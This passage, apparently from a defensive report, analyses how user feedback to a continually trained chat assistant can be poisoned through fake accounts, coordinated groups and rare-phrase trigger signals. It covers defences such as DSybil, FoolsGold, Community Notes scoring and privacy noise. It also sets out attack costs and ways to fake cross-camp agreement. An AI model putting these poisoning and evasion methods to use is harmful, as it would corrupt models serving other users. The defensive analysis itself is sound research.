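On Digg, a site where people voted for news stories, they found that *D* was below 5 for *f* = 0.6, even when only 1% of users shared Alice's taste. It would have been about 240 if everyone had voted equally often. With *D* = 5, *p* = 0.5 and Digg's *W* of about 31,000, the formula's upper limit is 600 bad recommendations when *M* is 10,000 and 1,200 when *M* is 10 billion. In a more exact calculation for someone who reads 20 stories a day for a year, at most about 12% of the recommendations were bad with 10 billion fake votes per item. If the attack began after the person had used DSybil for a day, the maximum fell to about 6%, and after a month it fell to 4%. Picking at random would have given 50%, the share of bad stories on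 offer.

DSybil is consistent with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result because "unlimited" refers to all the fake identities that ever exist. Only *M* of them may vote on the same item, and DSybil loosely enforces this limit by making accounts solve computational puzzles during a serious attack. If *M* grew without limit, so would the number of bad recommendations. DSybil also needs honest heavy voters with similar tastes, a reasonable share of good items and feedback from Alice on everything she tries. Unlike the Influence Limiter, it doesn't keep total damage below a fixed *c*.

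This method depends on heavy voters, so it conflicts with the fixed caps described earlier. Limiting the chat assistant's most active users to 5 ratings a day would remove the votes that keep *D* small. Yu and colleagues found that honest users' activity matters far more than their number. If each honest user casts ten times as many votes, the loss falls to about a tenth, whereas ten times as many honest users reduce the logarithm by only about 3. An operator who combines the two methods could therefore cap only accounts without a record and raise a user's cap as they earn trust.

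### What a good record can hide

A common way to screen newcomers is a trial period, such as ignoring an account until it has made 10 correct ratings. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker can make 10 correct ratings and then cheat. The system ignores those 10 ratings, so they help nobody. The Influence Limiter is stricter because an account earns influence only by improving actual predictions, and loses it by making them worse.

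But an attacker can improve a prediction without giving users anything they wouldn't have had anyway. If an item is obviously good, the first accounts to rate it get credit for moving the prediction, even if honest users would have done the same a few minutes later. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to methods that reward voters for being early. In the worked example, ten such ratings give an account a balance of about 1. Twenty accounts could then do damage of about 20, although the operator set *c* at 1. The guarantee still formally holds, because it subtracts the help the accounts appeared to give from the damage they did.

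An attacker could earn influence by rating answers about film plots, then use it to shift an answer on a more important subject, such as medicine. Tracking influence separately for each subject would prevent this, but users would then have to start with almost no influence on each one.

Resnick and Sami regard delayed damage as an important open problem. Their method measures only how a rating immediately changes the prediction for the rated item. A rating can also alter later predictions about other items, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for this. For a continually updated language model, most of a rating's effect is of this kind, and the harm may appear weeks later in conversations with other people. Nobody can easily trace the harm back to that rating, so the rater's balance does not go down.

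The method also needs a later verdict on the same item. A film has thousands of viewers, but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer. Some feedback can be checked later, for example when a program passes its tests or a programmer keeps the code for months. For advice, style or a disputed fact, there may never be an independent verdict.

People with unusual needs may do better under earned influence than under a median, because both the Influence Limiter and DSybil can judge raters by how well they serve a particular person. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol with a similar advantage for users deciding whether to interact with each other, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. But when everyone uses the same model weights, raters would naturally be judged by how well they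 serve the whole population, so a rater who is right about a minority's needs may be scored as wrong.

### Community Notes: a record based on agreement

X's Community Notes is a large working system that relies on users' records without having an independent verdict. Contributors write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X fits a small statistical model to all these ratings to decide which notes to display. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give its core formula:

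predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The model estimates all of these from the ratings. X normally displays a note only if *i*ₙ is above 0.40.

For a single note, this amounts to drawing a line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope is *f*ₙ, and the line's height at the centre determines *i*ₙ. Suppose everyone at +0.5 rates a note 1 and everyone at −0.5 rates it 0. The height at the centre is then 0.5, and a thousand more supporters at +0.5 would hardly change it. If both sides rate the note 1, the height is 1. The note's score therefore depends more on agreement between the two sides than on the number of votes.

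Raters also have records. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains that a contributor needs at least 10 ratings, and a score of at least 0.66, before their ratings count in a second round of scoring. The score is

(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*,

where *t* is the number of ratings the contributor made before the outcome was known, and *s* is how many of those matched the outcome. The penalty *h* counts notes that the contributor called helpful although other raters had clearly marked them as abusive. With 30 matches in 40 ratings, a contributor scores 0.75 and qualifies. A single abusive note lowers the score to 0.5, and the contributor's ratings no longer count. Newcomers to the programme also start slowly. Under rules from 2022, in Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*, they began with a rating score of zero and had to reach five before they could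 write notes.

This system treats raters as right when they agree with the final consensus, which enough attackers can change. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Some raters voted against every note they considered helpful. The filter removed most of them while they made up less than about 10% of raters, but failed when they reached about 12%. By then, they had shifted the outcomes so far that their ratings matched them, and every published note was unhelpful.

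The simulated attackers did not need to coordinate. When they did, and voted only against helpful notes from one side, about 20% of raters were enough to suppress all of those notes without affecting the other side's. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. These results depend on Truong and colleagues' assumptions about how people vote, and even without attackers the algorithm left at least 30% of helpful notes unpublished. In a June 2025 dataset with 1.15 million raters, 12% would be about 138,000 accounts.

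An attacker targeting particular notes needs far fewer accounts. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that tried to remove corrections from 84 tweets by Conservative politicians during the 2024 UK election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets, and an unusually large share of the notes disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. It also reports that their arguments were not always wrong, so some of the notes might have disappeared without the accounts' involvement.

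### Faking agreement between camps

Selvam and colleagues showed how a few accounts can make it look as though both camps support a note. The attacker first gives each account a voting history that suggests a chosen viewpoint. To do this, the attacker trains a small network to predict *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ from a note's text, then has each account rate notes as a sincere person with that viewpoint probably would. Accounts from both ends of the viewpoint range then rate the target note as helpful. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes covered most of the range of real viewpoints.

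In X's real data, fewer than 10 extra ratings would have lifted many notes above the 0.40 threshold:

| Notes with a score below | Attackers' viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The accounts in the simulation reached the narrower range, so 7.0% is a better estimate than the 10.7% in the paper's abstract. The attack was weakest on notes that most people had already rejected. For other notes, Selvam and colleagues estimate that 10 votes cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

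They also found that a rating of "not helpful" can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose all the existing raters are at −0.5 and gave the note a 1, and another rater at −1 gives it a 0. The line through these points slopes steeply upward and reaches 2 at the centre. The real model penalises extreme values, which reduces the effect but does not always remove it. A record of past accuracy does not protect against this, because the effect comes from the rater's position.

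These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly vote together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. These checks make an attacker who keeps reusing the same accounts easier to detect. Once a note is displayed, more honest users rate it, and their ratings may remove it again. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they know these defences well but also have an interest in describing them favourably.

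After finding the attack, the team added a defence that stops attackers from choosing what to rate. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note, then scores it using only their ratings. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample, which would raise the cost per note from about $30 to $3,000.

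The chat assistant's operator could use the same idea to get the verdicts that earned influence requires. Suppose it asks 1,000 randomly chosen users a day to each judge an answer that someone else received and agreed to share. Twenty hostile accounts among 100,000 would together get about one request every five days, and they couldn't choose the subject. The operator could then give more influence to users whose ordinary ratings agree with these judgements. But random users would be poor judges of a medicine's dose, so someone could lose influence for correcting a wrong one. For such subjects, the operator would need verdicts from experts.

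## Fake accounts: making one person count once

Clipping, privacy noise, medians and earned influence limit how much each account can shift the model, but one person can run many accounts. Someone with *m* accounts can move the chat assistant's weights by up to *m* × η*C*/*N* in one update and change the odds of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(*m*ε). Security researchers call using many fake accounts in this way a *Sybil attack*.

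A few fake accounts can corrupt what a model learns about a subject if few honest users supply data on it. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit recogniser on data from ten honest participants, each of whom held examples of a different digit. Adding one fake participant who labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of 1s that way. Two fake participants raised that to 96.2%, because only one honest participant had any 1s.

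### Why an operator can't simply count people

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that no large system can reliably tell people apart without a trusted authority. He considered a computer that knows others only through the messages they send. Without an authority, that computer can either test newcomers itself or rely on accounts it has already accepted to vouch for them.

A test has to require something that one person could not do twice, such as solving a puzzle that uses computing time. If the puzzle takes a cheap phone one minute, an attacker whose computer is 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and open 1,000 accounts. A harder puzzle would slow the attacker, but it would slow people with cheap phones just as much. Everyone would also have to take the test at the same time, because otherwise even the cheap phone could open 1,440 accounts a day by solving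 one puzzle after another.

Vouching fails too, because if five accepted accounts can admit a newcomer, an attacker who obtains five accounts can admit any number of others. An attacker with only one cheap phone can also succeed if honest users test newcomers at different times. With 100 such users, the attacker can approach each group of five under a different name and get 20 fake accounts admitted.

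Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator. A chat assistant has an operator, but like a peer in such a network, the operator sees only messages. It therefore has to rely on an organization that knows more about its users, such as a phone company, a bank or a government. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that *The Sybil Attack* offers no way to ensure that such an authority gives each person only one identity. An operator's checks make extra accounts harder to get but don't rule them out.

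### Phone numbers, fees and waiting periods

Platforms usually check new users by texting a code to their phones. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracked their daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

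An attacker can usually register in a country where phone numbers are cheap and use the account elsewhere, so they need only pay the price in the cheapest country the operator accepts. Refusing numbers from those countries would also shut out honest users there. Blocking virtual numbers, which exist only in software, is more promising. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%, largely because platforms recognise virtual numbers. Blocking these numbers would also shut out honest people who use internet phone services.

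The operator could also learn only from paying customers. If a subscription costs $20 a month, 20 accounts would cost an attacker $400 a month. That would stop a prankster, but a company promoting a product might pay it. The model would also no longer learn from anyone who can't afford a subscription.

Ignoring new accounts for some weeks burdens honest people less and gives the operator time to find fakes. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for NATO's strategic communications centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake likes, comments and followers on seven platforms and identified 30,011 accounts that supplied them. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, a Russian network. At the average rate, an attacker who wanted 20 accounts to survive a five-week wait would have to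 buy about 40. The real number is probably lower, because the accounts in the study had already delivered fake engagement, which made them easier to detect, while a waiting account can behave normally. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) makes the same objection to relying on an account's history.

Detecting a fake account after it has acted may be too late to undo its effect. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but their engagement remained on the site. A model likewise keeps what it learned from an account after that account is deleted.

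### Documents, devices and employers

*Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. An issuer that checks government documents comes close to the authority Douceur had in mind. Such checks also require the most from honest users, since some people have no suitable documents and others won't show them to a chatbot company.

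Attackers can respond by buying accounts that have already passed the check. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account shops by the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that offers TikTok accounts with real-name verification already completed. Even so, a document check makes attackers rely on stolen identities or on people willing to sell or lend their own, and both are harder to get in bulk than phone numbers.

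A limit per device or internet address is less intrusive, but it makes a family with one computer, or everyone in a library, share one allowance. The vendors who sell phone verifications also route traffic through mobile networks to hide where it comes from. Douceur warned that address checks depend on whoever assigns the addresses, and that an unrelated technical change by that party can weaken the checks without anyone noticing.

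The operator could treat a company as one user by giving everyone with the same company email domain a shared allowance. Employees who wanted to promote their firm could avoid the limit by signing up with personal addresses, so it would mostly affect colleagues who used their work addresses honestly.

### Weighting accounts by friendship

Fake accounts are easy to create, but friendships with honest people are harder to get because the other person has to agree. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) uses this difference to protect sites where people rate businesses or videos. Each friendship can carry at most one unit of weight. The method sends as much weight as possible through the network from everyone who has rated an item to the person reading the ratings, and each rating counts for the amount that arrives from its rater. An attacker with three links to honest users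 can get a total weight of at most three, whether the attacker has one account or 1,000.

A rule that prevented any gain from extra accounts would also ignore most honest users. Suppose a reader has two friends who know each other. If one of them opens a second account and moves the link with the other friend to it, the new account looks like a real person with two separate paths to the reader. To prevent any gain from this trick, the system would have to give zero weight to everyone with more than one path to the reader, which on a real network means almost everyone. Iolaus therefore allows some gain from fake accounts but limits it.

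Attackers can respond by befriending real users or by paying honest users for ratings. Iolaus counters bought ratings by converting each rating into a rank among all the ratings that person has given. Most people have rated very little, so a top score from a randomly chosen user counts for less.

The method suits a social network better than a chat assistant, whose users normally have no links to each other. It also calculates the weights separately for each reader, but a shared model has to serve everyone at once. Honest people with few friends would have little influence on the model.

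### Reducing the weight of accounts that act alike

If one person runs many accounts for the same purpose, the changes they propose should point in similar directions. FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues developed, looks for this similarity:

1. Add up all the changes that each account has proposed so far.
2. Compare the direction of this total with that of every other account. The similarity is 1 if two totals point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
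3. Find each account's highest similarity to any other account, *s*.
4. Reduce the account's weight according to *s*.

If at least one account resembles no other, and with the researchers' standard setting, the weight is

ln[(1 − *s*) / *s*] + 0.5,

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. An account keeps its full weight up to a similarity of about 0.38 and loses all of it from about 0.62.

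FoolsGold has an extra rule to protect honest accounts that happen to resemble a fake. Suppose an honest account has a similarity of 0.6 to a fake, while the fakes have a similarity of 0.99 to each other. FoolsGold multiplies the honest account's 0.6 by 0.6/0.99, which gives 0.36. This lower similarity raises the account's weight from about 0.09 to 1.

In the most extreme test, 990 fake participants attacked a digit recogniser that had only 10 honest ones, and FoolsGold stopped the attack. A median would have failed with far fewer attackers. FoolsGold also doesn't require the operator to guess how many attackers there are. It does poorly against a single attacker because it relies on attackers resembling each other, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule that discards outliers.

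Attackers who know about FoolsGold can make their accounts behave less alike, but this weakens their combined effect on the model, so they need more accounts. In one test, an attacker who stayed well hidden needed at least 10 fake accounts for every honest participant with opposing data, compared with slightly more than one under ordinary averaging.

For a chat assistant, the main difficulty is that honest users can also act alike. If 500 people correct the same wrong medicine dose, their proposed changes may be so similar that FoolsGold treats them as one attacker. In the FoolsGold experiments, honest participants remained distinguishable even when they drew on the same pool of data, but the method still wrongly penalised one of them in a test on network intrusions. It also makes each account's weight depend on what others send, so the simple bound of η*C*/*N* on the effect of removing one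 account no longer holds.

The server also has to see every account's changes separately, which rules out secure aggregation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. The assistant's 100,000 accounts would need about 5 billion comparisons.

### What 100 poisoned ratings cost

With a cap of 5 ratings a day, an attacker needs 20 accounts to supply, in one day, the 100 poisoned examples that were enough for Hillel and colleagues. In general, if the attack takes *R* ratings, the cap is *b* and an account costs *p*, the accounts cost

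*p* × *R* / *b*.

The table applies this formula to several prices. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected the prices for ready-made accounts in late 2025, and the phone prices come from the University of Cambridge. These prices are for social media and other online services, so they only suggest what accounts on a chat assistant might cost.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | Cap of 5 (20 accounts) | Cap of 1 (100 accounts) |
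|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made Instagram account | €0.008 | €0.16 | €0.80 |
| Ready-made VKontakte account | €0.715 | €14.30 | €71.50 |
| UK phone verification | $0.10 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| US phone verification | $0.26 | $5.20 | $26.00 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $98.60 | $493.00 |
| Monthly subscription (assumed price) | $20.00 | $400.00 | $2,000.00 |

Without a cap, an attacker would need only one US account, which costs $0.26. With a cap of 5 ratings a day, an attacker who wants to finish in one day needs 20 accounts, which cost $5.20, but one who can wait 20 days still needs only one. A cap of 5 ratings per 30 days would stop a single account from succeeding within a month, but it would also discard 97% of the average honest user's ratings.

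The attacker also has to produce the ratings. Surfshark (2026), a study by a company that sells privacy software, found that 1,000 random positive comments cost $93 on YouTube, $104 on Instagram and $140 on TikTok, while 1,000 views cost between $1.40 and $6.70. Poisoning a chatbot takes suitable prompts as well as votes, so comments are probably a better comparison than views. At those prices, 100 comments would cost between $9.30 and $14.

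Paying real people can also be cheap. Tricomi's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Social Network Analytics*, lists ten services that promised real people and charged $2.00 to $5.94 per 100 followers, or $3.82 on average. This is the full price list for *Are We All in a Truman Show?* (2022), which examined Instagram users who sell engagement from their own accounts. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026), a study of how groups manipulate recommenders, cites the 2022 paper for a cost of $0.80 to $3.00 per 100 real users. That range needs correcting, because $0.80 is the listed price of 100 low-quality fake followers. Steering a chatbot would presumably cost more per person, since following someone takes only one click. But the hired accounts belong to real people, so they could pass phone checks and even proof of personhood.

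The operator can also use prices to choose *k*, the number of hostile accounts to withstand. An attacker with $100 can buy 384 US phone verifications. To stop that many accounts from raising a 5% endorsement rate above 7%, the operator needs an ε of about 0.0009, compared with 0.017 for 20 accounts. The Influence Limiter works better against large numbers of fakes, because how much it restricts honest raters grows only with the logarithm of that number. An operator could set it to withstand a million accounts, which would cost $260,000 to verify.

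Caps alone won't deter an attacker who has a lot to gain. If planting a false claim is worth $10,000 to a company and takes 100 ratings, a cap of 5 ratings per account means the company needs 20 accounts. The attack is then unprofitable only if each account costs more than $500.

### When AI agents run the accounts

AI agents can do much of the work of opening and running accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a program that registered accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, using paid services to receive the verification codes. X and Instagram usually added a puzzle meant to tell humans from machines, which another paid service could solve. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. Registration therefore needs little human labour, even without an advanced AI agent.

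AI makes more difference once the accounts exist. An analysis by the company Cyabra, included in the same report, found that newer fake accounts use AI-generated text and images to blend into existing conversations instead of posting large amounts of spam. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. An agent that can give each account its own interests and writing style, and keep it active for weeks, makes both waiting periods and similarity checks less effective.

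These findings don't show that AI has made the accounts themselves cheaper, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that ready-made fake accounts cost more in 2025 than in 2024, though most were still very cheap. An agent can write a thousand plausible prompts, but it still needs a phone number, a payment or a document for each account if the operator requires one. As agents improve, operators will have to rely less on how an account behaves and more on such requirements, which exclude a larger number of honest people.

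## Groups of real users acting together

Identity checks that stop one person from posing as many don't stop a *coordinated group*, which is several real people who supply data according to a shared plan. Suppose 1,000 of the chat assistant's 100,000 users agree on a forum to upvote answers that recommend a certain product. Each has one account, a working phone number and a passport, so even a perfect proof of personhood would let them all through. It would also let through people hired to do the same thing. The plan can also be a helpful one, since the same 1,000 users could instead agree to downvote answers that give a wrong medicine dose.

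### Planting a shared signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, provided the model that later studies of such groups build on. A share α of the users change their data according to a common rule, while everyone else behaves as usual. The operator then trains on a mixture:

training data = α × (the group's data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

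One possible goal is to plant a signal. The members add something unusual to their data, such as a rare phrase, and attach the label they want the model to associate with it. Their success is the probability that the trained model gives that label when someone uses the signal. The *critical mass* for a given level of success is the smallest α that reaches it.

A rare phrase needs few people because ordinary data contain little evidence against the chosen label. Imagine a classifier that gives each input the label that most often accompanied it in training. On an input with the phrase, the group loses only if another label's lead in the ordinary data outweighs the group's own examples. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already contains the phrase, and Δ the largest lead, from 0 to 1, that another label has there. Adding up the inputs on which the group can lose gives

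success ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α.

Suppose the phrase appears in one in 10,000 ordinary examples and Δ is 1, the worst case for the group. A group that supplies 1% of the data then succeeds at least 99% of the time. For a success rate of 90%, the critical mass is at most 0.1% of the data, or 100 of the assistant's users if everyone contributes equally. If the phrase is ten times rarer, 10 users are enough. The group has less control over a model that fits its training data less closely.

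Hardt and colleagues tested group action on nearly 30,000 freelancers' resumes, using a small language model that tagged each resume with skills such as web development. When group members inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words and changed the labels, fewer than 125 altered resumes among 25,000 were enough to control the model's output consistently. When members could change only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the resumes that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The model then included the skill in its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first. Chat users fall between these two cases, since they choose the prompt and the vote but the model writes the answer.

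Hardt and colleagues argue that a single user of a large platform is largely powerless because they supply so little of the data. This assumes that everyone supplies about the same amount. The assistant's heaviest user gives 500 ratings a day, so without a cap that person can supply as much data as a whole group. With a cap of 5 ratings a day per user, supplying 125 examples in one day takes 25 people, so an attacker with only one account has to recruit 24 others.

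### One song in each playlist

In some plans, each member does so little that no reasonable cap on individual contributions would stop the group. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist of their own. The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer has deployed, which suggests songs to follow the start of a playlist. They trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists and treated each playlist as one user.

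Putting the song at the same position in every playlist hardly worked. A small group did much better by placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists include that rare song, so a single example can determine what the model recommends after it. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular songs that many members' playlists shared.

A group with as few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the training data, got the song recommended at up to 25 times its share of the training playlists. An average song that appeared equally often got about a fortieth as many recommendations. The absolute effect was still small, since 25 times 0.006% is about 0.15% of playlists. A group with 2% of the playlists got the song recommended at about 10 times its share, or for about 20% of playlists.

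The fans need to know which songs are rare across the whole service, but they can estimate this from public data. Using stream counts from Spotify's website, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the effect it would have had with complete information. The model's overall accuracy barely changed, and the artists who lost recommendations were of all levels of popularity. An operator who monitored only average quality would therefore probably miss the campaign. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that artists who are already popular, or one person who controls many playlists, could use the same method.

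### When several groups act at once

Groups can also interfere with each other. In Karan, Karahalios and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), two groups planted signals in the same resume classifier. Each succeeded nearly 100% of the time when it acted alone, but in some cases success fell to nearly 25% when both acted. In a second experiment, where groups tried to promote or demote films by changing their ratings, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

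Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the formula of Hardt and colleagues to cover this. For a perfectly trained classifier, a group with share α has

success ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − *A*) / α − *o* × *R* / α.

*A* is the combined share of all the groups, *R* is the share of users in groups that want a different label, and *o* is the largest share of another group's data that contains this group's signal. A group with 1% of the users and a phrase that appears in one in 10,000 ordinary examples succeeds at least 99% of the time when it acts alone. If groups that want a different label have 3% of the users and the phrase appears in 20% of their data, the last term is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the guarantee falls to 39%. If the other groups want the same label, that term is zero.

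The formula requires information about the other groups that an organiser may not have. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derived bounds that a group can calculate from its own data and partial knowledge of the others. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US Census data.

An operator can't rely on rival campaigns to cancel each other out. If *o* is zero because the groups use entirely different phrases, neither group reduces the other's guarantee, and the model may learn both associations.

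### What privacy noise does to a group

Group privacy multiplies ε by the number of people in the group, so even an ε of 1 per person becomes 500 for a group of 500, which formally rules out almost nothing. The noise may still hinder the group in practice. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) studied this effect for DP-SGD in *Crowding Out the Noise*.

Their theory gives the group a strong position. The members see the current weights, know how the operator clips, and choose new data at every step to pull the model towards target weights of their choice. Let *D* be the initial distance from the target and *v* the strength of the group's pull relative to the remaining distance. After *T* steps, the remaining distance is at most

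(1 − η*v*)^*T* × *D* + [1 − (1 − η*v*)^*T*] / *v* × σ*C* / *n* × [√*d* + √(2 ln(1/*f*))],

except with a small probability *f*. Here *n* is the batch size and *d* the number of weights. The first part is the contraction term, which shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. The second is the noise penalty, which grows towards a ceiling as the steps accumulate. A larger group has a stronger pull, so it closes the distance faster and also suffers a smaller penalty.

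Suppose the assistant has a million trainable weights, *n* = 100,000, σ = 5, and *C* and η are both 1. The target is 1 away, and honest users' changes cancel out. Clipping limits the push from a group of 1% of users, *v*, to at most 0.01 per step. The noise penalty approaches 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is more than the initial distance, so the bound guarantees no progress toward the target. For a group of 10%, *v* can be 0.1 and the penalty approaches 0.5, so the group is almost certain to get at least halfway.

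This guarantees the group a minimum level of success but gives the operator no upper limit on it. A group will probably do better than the minimum, because the proof overstates the effect of noise. It adds up the noise from different steps as if it all pointed the same way, although independent noise partly cancels, and it counts noise in directions that hardly affect the model's answers.

The evidence that privacy makes real campaigns harder therefore comes from the experiments. Solanki and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs, handwritten digits, resumes and records of bank customers. In the image experiments, group members added a small patch or a faint grid of pixels to their pictures and gave them all the same label. The researchers varied ε from 15 down to 1, at three clipping thresholds, and looked for the critical mass, the smallest group that succeeded almost every time.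 The critical mass rose as ε fell, including when a method set the clipping threshold automatically.

The operator pays for this with accuracy, as the table shows for the middle clipping threshold.

| Data | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Resumes | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

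Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't use privacy to block significant influence by a group without making its own model uncompetitive. The results on photographs strongly support this: even with the best of the three thresholds, accuracy fell from 86% to 57% at ε = 1. The digit and bank results support it less well, since those models lost only a few points. On an easy task, an operator may be able to raise the critical mass with little loss of accuracy, but a larger group can still reach it.

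### Forty users and a "Not Interested" button

A group can also do harm through a feature designed to protect users. De Toni and colleagues study a recommender built to guarantee that the average share of unwanted videos stays below a chosen limit. The system predicts how likely each person is to report each video as "Not Interested" and removes videos for which that likelihood is above a threshold. It uses past reports from a sample of users to set one threshold for everyone.

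Hostile reports make this filter stricter. Let *a* be the promised limit, *Q* the number of users in the sample, *K* the number of hostile users among them, and *h* the share of reported videos in those users' recommendations. The expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else is then at most

*a* − *K* × *h* / (*Q* + 1),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the system promises that at most 0.1% of recommended videos will be unwanted. If *Q* + 1 is 4,000 and 40 hostile users have reported 10% of the videos in their lists, they use up 40 × 0.1/4,000 = 0.1%, the whole allowance. The filter must then remove practically everything that any other user might report.

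This makes the recommendations worse, even though it seems safer, because the system fills the gaps with videos that people have already watched without reporting them. In simulations with data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, up to 80% of recommendations were repeats during the strongest attack. A group of 40 users, 1% of the population, reduced recommendation quality for everyone else by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, which gives the most weight to relevant videos near the top of the list.

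The attackers in this worst case reported the videos with the lowest predicted risk, which forced the filter to remove almost everything else first. This required the platform's internal risk scores, which users can't normally see. De Toni and colleagues also tested attackers who used a video's number of likes instead. When eight users reported 10% of the videos they saw, quality fell by about 2% if they used likes and about 10% if they used the internal scores. Attackers without the scores had little effect if they reported less than 1% of what they saw.

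The group could not suppress content of its choice. Reporting every video in one category reduced that category's exposure no more than reporting the same number of random videos, because the threshold depends on how many videos people report, not which ones. The researchers recalculated only the threshold and did not retrain the recommender, so a campaign against one category might work in a system where reports also change the predicted risks.

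A few users who report a lot in good faith could also make the filter stricter for everyone. De Toni and colleagues propose calculating a separate threshold for each user from that user's own reports, so that a report mainly affects the person who made it. During the strongest attack, this raised nDCG for other users by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the shared threshold. It also removed about 99% of the repeats.

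### Keeping feedback with the person who gave it

The operator can apply the same principle to other kinds of feedback by confining each user's effect to that user's own results, rather than capping each user's effect on a shared model. Confinement works even against very large groups, because no member can change anyone else's results.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a way to adapt a language model to each user without changing the shared weights. The method uses a user's corrections and other feedback to calculate a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to that user's preferences. When the user asks something, the system adds this direction to the frozen model's activity. Someone who keeps praising flattery may therefore get a more flattering assistant without making it more flattering for anyone else.

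Users no longer benefit from each other's feedback. If one user corrects a wrong medicine dose, the next person still gets the wrong one. Learning is also much slower. In the earlier bandit example, each user needed about 500,000 ratings alone but only about 5 when honest users pooled their feedback. New users haven't yet given any feedback for the system to learn from. De Toni and colleagues suggest giving them a preset threshold or borrowing one from friends or similar users. But borrowing lets one person's reports affect others again, and an attacker could try to become the user whose threshold the system copies.

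Limiting feedback's effect to the user who gave it therefore suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. An operator could apply feedback about tone and length only to that user, and let feedback about errors change the shared model up to a cap. But someone would have to separate the two kinds of feedback, and a group promoting a product would naturally present its preference as a correction.

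### One, twenty and a thousand users

The table compares the protections for the chat assistant, which has 100,000 users, when 1, 20 or 1,000 of them act together. Each row measures something different, so the entries are best compared across a row.

| Protection and measure | 1 user | 20 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 5 ratings: ratings supplied per day | 5 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Clipping: largest movement of the weights per day | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
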